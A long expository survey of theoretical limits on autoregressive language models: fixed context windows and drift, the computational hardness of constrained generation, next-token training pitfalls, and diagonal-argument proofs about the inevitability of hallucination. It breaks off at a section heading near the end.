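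Zhou's experiments used very small models, a vocabulary of 32 and texts of at most 64 tokens. On texts of 32 tokens, the transformer recalled all ten pairs, the most that Zhou tried, while two versions of Mamba recalled only one. Replacing one of four Mamba layers with an attention layer raised the number of pairs recalled from one to seven. But none of the fixed-state models used as much as 0.1% of the capacity that the bound allows, so something other than the bound must have limited their recall.

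Most stories need far fewer than 77,000 unrelated facts, and ordinary text takes less memory to store than random pairs because one fact often implies another. The hero's name takes only 10 bits, and a window of 1,000 tokens can hold about 15,600 bits, so the model in the example has room for the name. It fails because a window keeps the most recent tokens whether or not they matter, and the last 1,000 tokens are all filler.

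### Restating the name

More frequent mentions solve this problem. If the story gives the hero's name every 900 tokens, the window always contains the previous mention when the next one is due. The name can then travel any distance, even though no window ever covers more than 1,000 tokens. (Software can do something similar by summarising old text or keeping notes.)

However, each mention is now copied from an earlier copy. Suppose the model miscopies the name with probability 0.1%, replacing it with one of the other 999. Covering 10,000 tokens takes about a dozen copies, and the original name survives them with probability 0.999¹² ≈ 98.8%. After 1,000 copies, or 900,000 tokens, the probability falls to 37%. As in Kääriäinen's copying example, the model then keeps copying the wrong name. With 1,000 names, a second error hardly ever restores the right one. In the very long run, every name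 is equally likely, regardless of the original.

LeCun's argument depends on the risk of error staying above some positive minimum, and a fixed window can guarantee this. The number of possible windows is finite, so if the model has some chance of miscopying in each of them, one of those chances is the smallest, and the risk can't fall below it however long the text gets.

The floor can be extremely low, though. Suppose nine mentions of the name fit in the window and the model copies the version that appears in most of them. The name can then change only if at least five of the nine are wrong. If each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, this happens about once in eight trillion copies. The risk falls exponentially with the number of mentions in the window but never reaches zero.

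### Losing the prompt

In the long run, a model with a fixed window loses everything in the prompt, as long as every token always has some chance of coming next. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove this in the preprint *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* by treating the contents of the window as the state of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each step adds a new token and, if the window is full, drops the oldest. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) uses the same construction for n-gram models, which include trigram models. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K tokens, the number of states is finite, about V^K. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 1,000, that is about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

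Because any token can follow any window, any full window can lead to any other in K steps. By the theory of finite Markov chains, the process therefore has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the long-run frequency of each window, and it approaches this distribution from every starting point. Far enough into an endless text, a given passage would be equally likely whatever the prompt was. The passage might still be fluent and sensible, but it would have no connection with the prompt.

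Zekri and colleagues also bound how long this takes. After n tokens, the probability of each window differs from its long-run value by at most

(1 − 2δ)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows that fit into n tokens, and δ is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps.

For a real model, this bound is almost useless. The probabilities of reaching the V^K possible windows sum to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/V^K. With the numbers above, the bound doesn't fall appreciably until the text is more than 10⁴⁶⁹⁸ windows long. The chain can settle much sooner than the bound suggests. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model with two tokens and a window of three. Its chain settled after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not settled after a million steps.

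### Text as a row of atoms

The preprint *Topological constraints on self-organisation in locally interacting systems* (Sacco, Sakthivadivel and Levin, 2025) reaches a related conclusion from the physics of magnets. In a simple model of a magnet, each atom points up or down, and neighbouring atoms have lower energy when they point the same way. The energy is lowest when all the atoms point the same way, but heat keeps flipping some at random.

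Whether the atoms stay aligned depends on how they are arranged. In a flat sheet, a patch of flipped atoms has a border where neighbours point in opposite directions, and a larger patch has a longer border, which takes more energy. At low temperatures, flipped patches therefore stay small and most atoms remain aligned. In a single row, a flipped stretch has only two ends, however long it is, so long stretches take no more energy than short ones, and the alignment breaks down at any temperature above zero.

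A text is also a row, made of tokens. Sacco and colleagues give each token an energy equal to minus the logarithm of its probability given the ω tokens before it, on a scale where the most probable token has energy zero. A text's energy is the sum of its tokens' energies, so improbable texts have high energy. The counterparts of "all up" and "all down" are stored patterns, which we can think of as rival ways to continue the text. For example, the hero might always be Anna in one pattern and always Ben in another.

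Now suppose a text has m such patterns and switches from one to another at some point. The switch adds energy only in windows that contain tokens from both sides of it. There are at most ω such windows, so if each adds at most E, the switch adds at most ωE in total.

Against this cost, there are many ways to switch. A text of L tokens has L − 1 places for a switch and m − 1 other patterns to switch to. The entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, therefore rises by ln[(m − 1)(L − 1)]. Physicists combine energy and entropy into a quantity called free energy, F. At temperature T, the switch changes it by

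ΔF ≤ ωE − T ln[(m − 1)(L − 1)].

When ΔF is negative, texts with a switch are together more probable than the text without one. The energy term ωE stays the same as the text gets longer, while the logarithm keeps growing, so ΔF must eventually become negative. A switch at any one point may be very unlikely, perhaps only e^(−ωE/T) times as likely as no switch, but a long enough text has so many points where a switch could happen that one probably does. Sacco and colleagues conclude that an autoregressive model with a fixed window can't keep to a single pattern forever.

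The versions of the hero's story fit this account. With 10,000 tokens of filler, no window contains both the old name and the new one, so a switch requires no slips and happens at the next mention 99.9% of the time. With one earlier mention in the window, a switch requires one slip of probability 0.001, which has an energy of 6.9, and the name lasts about e^6.9 ≈ 1,000 copies. With nine mentions, a switch requires five slips, with a total energy of about 35, and the name lasts more than ten trillion copies.

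### How long before a switch is certain to be favourable

The bound on ΔF becomes negative once (m − 1)(L − 1) exceeds e^(ωE/T). With two patterns and ωE/T = 20, that takes about 5 × 10⁸ tokens, the length of several thousand novels. With 1,000 patterns, one for each name, it takes about 490,000. Doubling the window to make ωE/T 40 raises the figure for two patterns to about 2 × 10¹⁷. For a window of 1,000 tokens with E/T = 1, it is about 10⁴³⁴. The length at which the proof applies grows exponentially with the window. A switch can come much earlier, since ωE is only an upper bound on the energy it adds, but the theorem doesn't establish how much earlier.

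Sacco and colleagues go further, claiming that their result explains why language models can't generate long, coherent text. They liken this failure to the disordered speech of people with schizophrenia and suggest the comparison as a way to understand hallucination. But the proof covers endless text and gives no reason to expect a switch within the few thousand tokens of a typical answer. They also note that the argument assumes a system in equilibrium, and that some systems take too long to reach equilibrium for the result to matter in practice.

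### When a switch is impossible

The argument also assumes that no token has infinite energy, meaning a probability of zero. If every route from one pattern to another goes through a token of probability zero, the first pattern lasts forever. The final step of a transformer never gives an exact zero, but the software that picks the tokens often sets probabilities to zero. Truncated sampling discards the least probable tokens, such as all those below 1%, and chooses among the rest. In the copying example, the 0.1% risk is divided among 999 wrong names, so each has a probability of about one in a million. Truncation removes them all, and the correct name persists indefinitely. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to a temperature of zero, has the same effect.

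In *General non-existence theorem for phase transitions in one-dimensional systems with short range interactions*, Cuesta and Sánchez criticise the common belief that a row of particles with short-range forces can never have a phase transition, an abrupt change such as the loss of magnetic order above a certain temperature. They describe Lev Landau's classic argument from the energy and entropy of a switch as heuristic. But they also give a rigorous result for rows in which, as in the text model, each site has finitely many states and forces have a finite range. Such a row can have a phase transition only if some configurations are forbidden, meaning that they have infinite energy.

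Forbidding some configurations doesn't always produce a phase transition. Cuesta and Sánchez illustrate this with a model zipper devised by the physicist Charles Kittel. Its links can open only in order from one end, and opening each link takes energy. If an open link can point in several directions, the zipper is closed below a certain temperature and open above it. If an open link can point in only one direction, there is no transition at any finite temperature, even though the links must still open in order.

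Truncated sampling may also fail to preserve a pattern. It can block a direct switch of hero from Anna to Ben, but the story could still make that switch through a series of tokens that are each fairly likely. It might introduce a friend called Ben, follow him for 1,000 tokens without mentioning Anna, and then start calling him the hero.

Order in a row is also possible when forces reach far enough. *Phase Transitions in one-dimensional nonequilibrium systems* lists long-range interactions as an exception, along with zero temperature and infinite energies. According to *Equilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, the general argument against order requires a limit on the interaction energy between everything to the left of a point and everything to the right. A fixed window provides such a limit, as long as no token has infinite energy. But while a text fits in the window, each new token can depend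 directly on all the earlier ones. If a story has called its hero Anna 500 times, a change to Ben conflicts with all 500 mentions, and the energy needed for a switch can keep rising as the text grows.

Even for a text longer than the window, the argument works only if there are at least two patterns to switch between. The hero's name is arbitrary, so only the earlier text can determine it. But a model can store the capital of Australia in its parameters, so it doesn't need an earlier mention of Canberra. A model that wrote only true statements about geography would never contradict itself, however short its window. A fixed window can therefore cause inconsistency only in details that came from the prompt or that the model made up, and only once they have left the window. It can't explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, because the whole prompt was in the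 window when the model answered.

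## The view that global constraints make the right next token hard to find

Even when all the earlier text fits in the window, the right next token can depend on text that the model hasn't written yet. Suppose a user asks for a line of verse that ends in "love". Some openings make that ending almost impossible to reach, so to choose the first word well, the model needs some idea of how the line could continue. For some kinds of text, under standard assumptions, no fast method can work this out, however much data the model was trained on.

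### Looking ahead

Call a text valid if it satisfies the constraint as a whole. The constraint might be a last word, a number of syllables, or global consistency. If we want only valid texts, in the same proportions as the model would otherwise produce them, the rule for choosing a token is

P(token | text so far, valid) = P(token | text so far) × P(valid | text so far, token) / P(valid | text so far).

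This is the definition of conditional probability. The preprint *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) applies it to one token at a time. P(token | text so far) is the model's ordinary next-token probability. P(valid | text so far, token) is the lookahead, the probability that the finished text will be valid if the model picks this token and then continues as usual.

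Suppose tokens A and B each have an ordinary probability of 0.5, and that 1% of continuations after A are valid, compared with 99% after B. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for A and 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 for B. These become 0.01 and 0.99 when rescaled to sum to 1, so A should come first in only 1% of valid texts.

Software that enforces constraints often uses masking instead. At each step, it sets the probability of any token that would break the constraint to zero and rescales the rest. Neither A nor B breaks the constraint by itself, so masking still picks A half the time. After A, it has to steer the text into the 1% of continuations that are valid, even if the model would hardly ever write them. The result satisfies the constraint, but texts that start with A are 50 times too common. The preprint *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) calls this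 a hidden bias because it comes from the method of generation and not from the training data.

A simple way to get the proportions right is to generate whole texts and throw away the invalid ones. In the example, half of all texts are valid, so this takes two attempts on average. If only one text in a billion is valid, it takes a billion.

Computing the lookahead exactly can be just as slow. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, the probability that a text of a given length ends in "love" is a sum over every text of that length that does, and the number of such texts grows exponentially with the length. Their method estimates the lookahead instead. For each likely next token, it drafts a continuation, scores it, and uses the score to estimate how similar texts would score. The method met requirements about toxicity, sentiment and topic more than 95% of the time. But a great many texts meet such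 requirements, and a rough estimate is much less useful when almost every continuation is invalid.

### Two hardness theorems

Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a fast method can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. A standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Take the formula

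(A or not B or C) and (A or not D).

Making A true is enough, and this is easy to check. But with 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of values, and nobody has found a fast method that always works. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.

The class #P, pronounced "sharp P", contains the corresponding counting problems, such as counting the combinations that make the formula true. Here, 11 of the 16 combinations do. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Counting is at least as hard as the yes-or-no question, because a count of zero means no.

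Pachet and Roy prove that finding the most probable text under an autoregressive model is NP-hard. Their proof constructs a model from a formula. For the formula above, the model writes four random bits for the values of A, B, C and D. If these values make the formula true, the model ends the text. Otherwise it adds one of two filler tokens, chosen at random, before ending the text. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, since this only requires checking the formula.

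Each of the 11 texts that solve the formula has probability 1/16. Each of the other texts has probability 1/32, because the choice of filler halves its probability. Finding the most probable text for a formula therefore either gives a solution or, if the text contains a filler, shows that there is none. A fast method for finding the most probable text would solve satisfiability.

Suppose a user requires the text to end immediately after the four bits. Then only the solutions are valid texts, so even finding one valid text is NP-hard. Exact lookahead also requires the total probability of all valid texts, which is 11/16 here. Multiplying this total by 16 gives the number of solutions, so computing it is #P-hard.

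"End after exactly four tokens" is a regular constraint, meaning that a program with a fixed amount of memory can check it in one pass. The difficulty comes entirely from the model, which has a satisfiability problem built into it. Requiring a fixed number of syllables is just as hard, as Pachet and Roy show by giving every token one syllable. Filling a gap between a given opening and a given ending is also as hard, because the ending constrains text that the model has to write before it.

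They suggest that these results explain why language models often miss a requested meter by one syllable. I don't find this convincing, because the theorems are worst-case results about models designed to be difficult, and they don't show that lines of English verse are difficult in the same way. Someone could also easily estimate the 11/16 by generating 1,000 texts and counting the valid ones. Such estimates fail only when valid texts are extremely rare, and twelve-syllable lines aren't that rare. A simpler explanation is that a model receives tokens, which don't show syllables, just as they didn't show DeepSeek-V3 the letters of "DEEPSEEK".

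### When lookahead is easy

Exact lookahead is fast when the text is a first-order Markov chain, meaning that each token depends only on the one before it. Suppose a language has two tokens, a and b. After a, the next token is a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. After b, each has probability 0.5. The text so far ends in a, and the third token from now must be b.

The calculation works backwards from the third token, which is b with probability 0.1 if the second token is a, and 0.5 if the second is b. The chance that the third token is b is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 if the first is a, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30 if the first is b. Multiplying these by the first token's ordinary probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126 for a and 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030 for b, which add up to 0.156. The first token should be b with probability 0.030/0.156, or about 19%, instead of the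 usual 10%.

The calculation keeps one number for each token at each position instead of listing every possible text. This is enough because everything relevant about the past is in the latest token. With a vocabulary of 10,000, each position takes about 10⁸ multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a minute. A regular constraint only makes this table of numbers somewhat larger. To get exactly twelve syllables, for instance, the program also tracks how many syllables the line has so far.

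If the next token depends on the last w tokens, the table needs an entry for every possible window, up to Vʷ of them for a vocabulary of V tokens. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a trigram model (w = 2) needs 10⁸ entries, which is manageable, but a window of ten tokens needs 10⁴⁰. A fixed window therefore makes exact lookahead possible in principle but no easier in practice. Many windows may be interchangeable, and a program could merge them, but Pachet and Roy's theorems rule out a fast method that works for every model unless P = NP.

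### Texts that are easier to write in another order

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025), a preprint whose main theorem is about what next-token training can achieve, also gives an example of something it can't. The example uses texts such as "The prime factors of 8051 are 83 × 97", in which the two primes are random and the first number is their product. A program can easily produce such texts by picking two primes, multiplying them, and then writing the sentence.

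An autoregressive model has to write the product first. By the time it reaches the factors, the text so far determines them, so the correct next-token distribution gives the right digit a probability of 1. But to find that digit, the model has to factor the product. A few dozen divisions are enough to factor 8,051, but no publicly known method could factor the product of two 300-digit primes in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

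Cao and Vempala assume that, once the primes are long enough, every fast algorithm factors such products at most 1% of the time. So as the primes get longer, the output of any ordinary autoregressive model eventually has a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the true texts. (Statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) The distance is this large because the factors are always correct in the true texts, but are correct with a probability of at most 1% in the model's output.

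This is stronger in one respect than the theorems about satisfiability, because the model fails on almost every sufficiently long text. Those theorems concern the worst case and would hold even if most formulas were easy. The example also shows that computation is a separate cause of failure from those discussed earlier. The model can fail even when the whole text fits in the window and it has made no earlier mistake, and endless training data wouldn't help.

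*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, a preprint by Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), measures how much this kind of difficulty adds to log loss. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on them. One-way functions can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Each text in the paper is a generated string of 2n bits followed by its seed of n bits.

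There are only 2ⁿ such texts, one for each seed, so a perfect model would have a log loss of n bits. Mazor and colleagues prove that for large n, every efficient autoregressive model has an excess loss (KL divergence) of nearly n bits, about a third of a bit for each of the 3n tokens. This failure would be visible in the average log loss, unlike forgetting a hero's name, which added only about 0.001 bits per token.

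The model usually goes wrong before it reaches the seed. A fast model can't distinguish generated strings from random ones, so in the first part it can do little better than choose bits at random. Only about one random string in 2ⁿ has a seed, so by the time the model has to write the seed, it has almost certainly written a string that no seed generates. If the seed came first, the task would be easy, because the model could choose n random bits and run the generator on them.

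### Easy to check, hard to write

The peer-reviewed paper *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that a text can be easy to check as a whole but hard to write one token at a time. Suppose every valid text is a formula followed by values that make it true. A fast program can check a complete text by putting the values into the formula. But a model that assigns probability only to valid texts must never write a formula that has no solution. It therefore needs to detect such formulas before it finishes writing them, which would require solving the satisfiability problem.

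Lin and colleagues prove that for some sets of texts like this, every standard autoregressive model gives positive probability to some invalid texts or zero probability to some valid ones. Such a model is misspecified in the statistical sense, and better training can't fix this, because the theorem holds even with unlimited computing power to choose the parameters.

The result depends on an assumption slightly stronger than the usual belief that NP-hard problems have no fast method. Because a trained model can store answers in its parameters, Lin and colleagues assume that NP-complete problems (the hardest ones in NP) stay hard even with the help of stored information for each problem length, as long as the size of that information grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. A larger store could list every answer, but the model would then have to grow faster than any such power as the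 texts got longer.

They compare several alternatives, each with a drawback. An energy-based model scores complete texts, so it can rule out every invalid text in the example, but there is no fast general way to generate texts from it. A latent-variable model writes some hidden tokens before the visible text. It can generate quickly, but finding the probability of a given text means adding up the contributions of all the hidden strings that could have led to it.

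### What scratch work can and can't do

A model that reasons in writing before it answers works much like a latent-variable model, with its scratch work as the hidden tokens. Such a model can easily generate Cao and Vempala's texts by picking two primes in its scratch work, multiplying them, and then copying the numbers into the final sentence in the required order. The same approach works for the seed and its string. Each token is still conditioned on the ones before it, but the tokens that determine the rest now come first.

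A model can't start by choosing the primes if a user supplies the product and asks for its factors. Scratch work does let it test one divisor after another in writing, which is more than it could do in the computation behind a single token. The early versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 did much better at saying whether 9,677 was prime when they reasoned first than when they had to answer at once. But scratch work of reasonable length allows only a reasonable number of steps, so if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, the model will still fail on large enough numbers.

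A model that can't find the factors doesn't have to state false ones. It could truthfully reply "I can't factor this number". The theorems prove that a fast model can't reproduce the distribution of texts in which the right answer always follows, but not that it must hallucinate. A model that has learned only from texts with answers in them may still make up an answer, because in its training data a number has always come after "The prime factors of 8051 are".

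### When training on correct text fails

The right next token is hard to compute when factoring, but a model can also fail to learn a token that is easy to compute. The peer-reviewed paper *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that critics of language models often conflate two separate problems. The first, which LeCun describes, is that errors compound during generation. The second is that a model trained by teacher forcing, on correct preceding text, may never become accurate at all.

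The distinction affects which fixes can work. Software that checks a model's output and backtracks after a mistake could recover a good plan if the model is nearly always right about the next step, but it cannot do so if the model did not learn the right step in training.

The experiment uses a map in which several separate paths lead away from a starting point, and the goal is the end of one of them. A small map might have the paths 12 → 7 → 31 → 88 and 12 → 45 → 3 → 60. The model receives the links in random order, along with the start, 12, and the goal, 60. It has to write the path 12, 45, 3, 60.

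The first step forwards requires a choice between 7 and 45, but the model could avoid that choice by tracing the path back from the goal, 60. The only link into 60 comes from 3, and the only link into 3 comes from 45. The model could then reverse the path it traced to write the answer.

Training on the correct answer makes this method hard to learn. When the model has to predict 3, it has already received 45, so it can find the link that starts with 45 and copy the other end. It can predict 60 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. The shortcut works for every token except the first choice, 45, so the model can learn the backward method only from that token.

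A single token provides very little feedback. Suppose the backward method takes five steps, and each has ten options, only one of which is right. With feedback on every step, the model would need to try at most 50 options. If the only feedback is whether the final result is correct, and any wrong step makes it incorrect, there are 10⁵ combinations to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under some assumptions about the learner, that the search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

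They trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and a Mamba model on 200,000 maps with random labels. The models learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, or 20% of the time with five paths. To test for the shortcut, the researchers gave the models a random first step, which was often wrong. In almost every setting, the models then followed that path to its end nearly 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

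These models made no further errors after the first step. Their errors did not build up with length, and a shorter path with the same number of branches would have given the same one-in-five result. A program could find the right path by trying each one in turn, but the program would then be doing the planning.

Training models to write the path backwards, from goal to start, made each token easy to find from the one before it and almost solved the problem. Accuracy rose sharply, even for models without any pretraining. This shows that the models had the capacity for the task and that the order of the tokens had kept them from learning it. Scratch work that contained the backward path would have a similar effect, although the model would first have to learn to write it.

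The researchers also tried "teacherless" training, in which they replaced the preceding answer tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so the model had to predict the whole path from the map. The model usually couldn't learn even the training examples. On some of the easier maps, though, it learned to solve new ones, and it learned the later steps before the earlier ones, as expected if it used the backward method. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) argues that some tokens in ordinary text are also unusually hard to learn from left to right. For planning tasks, it proposes discrete diffusion, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it strictly in order.

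Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction causes the same trouble. An author may decide on a backstory first, then write a conflict that depends on it, and reveal the backstory only later. A model trained on the finished novel can predict the resolution from the conflict and backstory that precede it, so it learns little about planning them together. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect such a model to write arbitrary conflicts and then force a resolution, though they acknowledge that this conjecture would be hard to test. Their maps are an extreme case, because a single token contains the entire decision. A novel spreads hints of what is coming over many pages, and each hint gives the model another chance to learn the connection.

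## The view that no computable model can be right on every question

*Hallucination is Inevitable*, a preprint by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), proves that for every computable language model there is some set of correct answers that it never fully learns, however much it trains. Unlimited time would let a program factor a 600-digit number, but it would not remove this limit. A model is computable if a program can work out its answer to any prompt in a finite number of steps, which is true of every language model in use.

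### A truth that contradicts every model

The proof is a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to compare the sizes of infinite sets. Suppose three models answer questions about which shops in a town open on Sundays.

| | Bakery | Pharmacy | Bookshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
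| Truth | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal. In a town where the truth matches that row, model 1 is wrong about the bakery, model 2 about the pharmacy and model 3 about the bookshop. Model 1 is right about the other two shops, but the argument needs only one error per model.

A fourth model would need a fourth shop. The method works even for an endless list of models, as long as the list of questions is endless too. For every i, the truth differs from model i's answer to question i, so no model in the list is right on every question.

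More training doesn't help, because Xu and colleagues treat every stage of a model's training as a separate entry in the list. The construction isn't circular, even though the models train on the truth and the truth depends on the models. The numbering starts at zero, and a model with j training examples never comes before position j. All its examples therefore come from earlier questions, whose answers the construction has already fixed.

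### What Xu and colleagues prove

In their definition, a ground truth gives every question exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates with respect to that truth if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong. Li and colleagues also set the threshold at one wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues' first theorem says that for any set of models that a program could list one after another, there is a computable truth on which every model in the set hallucinates. Models that run in polynomial time belong to such a set, and Xu and colleagues say that these include all current language models.

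The second theorem extends this to infinitely many errors per model. If two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so the proof uses questions with many possible answers, such as how many people work in each shop. The true answer to question i is a number that none of the first i models gave. If the first three models answer 4, 7 and 1 on question 3, the true answer could be 2. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, and model 100 is wrong on every question from the hundredth onwards.

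A third theorem is that for any single computable model, there is also a computable truth that the model gets wrong infinitely often. The truth is chosen after the model, to make the model fail. Because that truth is computable, some other program answers every question correctly. Anyone could add that program to the list of models, but there would then be a different truth that every model on the longer list gets wrong infinitely often.

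Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of the real one. This step is weak because the theorems show that each model fails on some possible set of facts, but not that it fails on the facts of our world.

Xu and colleagues also prove that if the truth belongs to a set of computable candidates that a program can list, some model learns it perfectly from finitely many examples. The model answers according to the first candidate in the list that fits all the examples so far. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the truth, and some example eventually contradicts each of them. Hallucination is therefore inevitable only if the range of possible truths is too wide for a program to list. Xu and colleagues also exempt systems that get information from outside their training examples, such as from a database,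 and models that never answer unfamiliar questions.

Xu and colleagues' experiments don't add much support for this view. Between December 2023 and May 2024, they asked five models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4, to list every string of a given length made of the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so models with limited running time must eventually fail. But all five had failed by length seven, where the answer has only 128 strings and 896 characters, far too short for running time to be the obstacle. All five also failed to identify the fifth character of strings with 256 or more characters, although Xu and colleagues give this as an example of a task that some models can learn perfectly.

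### One truth for all models

In the preprint *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the negative result by proving that there is a single truth on which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. They apply the construction with the shop workers to a list of all computable models. Such a list exists because every program is a finite string of symbols, although no program can generate the list.

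This stronger result holds only for a truth that can't be computed. If a program could compute it, that program would be a model with no errors.

Suzuki and colleagues also allow a question to have several acceptable answers. They give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove. A model asked whether it is true can correctly reply that the axioms don't settle it, so a question without a provable yes-or-no answer doesn't force a model to hallucinate.

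### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki and colleagues argue that errors can be rare despite their theorem. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never make an error, because people don't ask all questions equally often.

Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. Suppose also that a model has memorised the answers to the first 20 questions and gets all the others wrong. It fails on infinitely many questions, but their total probability is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. If it memorises the first 40 answers, its error rate falls to about one in a trillion, though it still gets infinitely many questions wrong.

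Their main positive theorem generalises this example. For any truth, even one that isn't computable, and any distribution of questions, a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. The theorem has three conditions:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions that people later ask.
- Every training answer is acceptable.
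- There are enough training examples.

Nobody can say in advance how many examples are enough without further information. To get a number that works for a range of distributions, the developer also needs to know an upper limit on how often long prompts occur.

The method in the proof memorises the training answers and returns an empty reply to anything new. If prompts are written in an alphabet of 27 symbols and 99.5% of them are at most 20 characters long, the formula in the proof requires about 2 × 10³⁴ examples to get the error rate below 1% with 99% confidence. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data can be huge and say they don't propose the method for practical use.

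They use it to show that the diagonal argument can't explain why hallucination is a practical problem. Better data and a better algorithm could make errors rare without contradicting the theorem, so if a model often hallucinates, the cause must lie in its data or its algorithm, including limits on computing time. This convincingly answers the claim that computability theory explains the error rates of chatbots. It gives much less reason for optimism about real models, which constantly receive prompts that no one has written before.

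### Questions outside the training data

A model with finite training data will eventually be asked questions its data doesn't cover. In an open world, the answers it has learned may not restrict the answers to these new questions. Xu and colleagues rely on this in a theorem about rankings. Suppose a model has learned the order in which 100 films came out and is then asked which of two other films came out first. The dates of the first 100 don't determine the answer, so the construction defines the correct answer as the opposite of the model's. It then adds the two films to the training data and does the same with another pair. However many films the model has learned, it is wrong about the next pair.

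The theorem depends on being able to work out the model's answer in advance. If a coin toss decided each answer instead, no fixed order would make the model wrong every time, and it would get about half the new pairs right.

Suzuki and colleagues adapt a result from statistics, called a no-free-lunch theorem, that does bound an average error rate. Take 1,000 equally common yes-or-no questions and a model that trains on 500 examples. At least 500 questions remain unseen. Averaged over all possible sets of answers, the model gets half the unseen questions wrong, whatever method it uses to guess. Its average error rate is therefore at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so there must be some set of answers on which its expected error rate is at least that high. With p possible answers per question, the bound becomes

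(p − 1)/(2p),

which approaches 50% as p grows.

This argument is closer to ordinary hallucination than the diagonal argument, because it concerns missing information and gives a rate. But the 25% rate applies only when the answers follow no pattern that the model can use. A model that has learned how English forms plurals can usually form the plural of a new word. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that a guarantee that holds with a realistic amount of data has to rest on some assumption about the patterns in language.

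### Three boundaries and an oracle

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in the AAAI 2026 proceedings, arranges the limits in a hierarchy. The models it considers assign probabilities to answers instead of always returning the same one.

The first bound comes from a version of the diagonal argument. Every answer to question i is defined as correct except the one to which model i gives the highest probability. If there are N possible answers, the model therefore gives the wrong one a probability of at least 1/N. For answers of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 10⁻⁴⁷, so a model could meet this bound and practically never give the wrong answer.

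The second boundary is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program existed, someone could write another program that used it to predict whether the new program would stop, and then did the opposite.

Shi and colleagues extend this to language models. Suppose a model gave the correct answer a probability above one half for all but finitely many programs. A programmer could store the answers to the exceptions in a table and use the model for the rest. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so every computable model must give the correct answer a probability of at most one half on infinitely many programs. This result is more natural than the diagonal one because it uses a question that people ask about software,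 but it is still a worst-case result.

The third boundary is the model's finite capacity. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each stores at most 128 billion bits, so it can't reproduce a random string much longer than that. Shi and colleagues suggest that this may be the most common boundary in practice, for example when someone asks for a particular paragraph of *1984* word for word. Making the model larger moves this boundary but not the other two.

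Their main remedy is an oracle, an imaginary device that returns the correct answer to every question in some class. They prove that there is a truth on which every ordinary model hallucinates but on which a model with the right oracle never does. The claim about the oracle is true almost by definition, since the model just copies the oracle's answers. An oracle also does not end the problem for good, because Turing's argument applies to programs that can consult one. No such program can always tell whether programs with the same oracle will halt.

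Shi and colleagues treat retrieval-augmented generation as an oracle. In this technique, software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. A real collection can be incomplete or wrong. In their own experiment, Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered about 98.6% of questions correctly when it had access to a set of invented scientific facts, but only 76.5% when they corrupted 15% of the data. A hybrid that also trained the model on frequently requested facts scored about 96.5% with the original data and 92.3% with the corrupted data. Retrieval clearly helps a model with facts it doesn't know, but retrieving documents about programs doesn't solve the halting problem.

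### An auction among the model's parts

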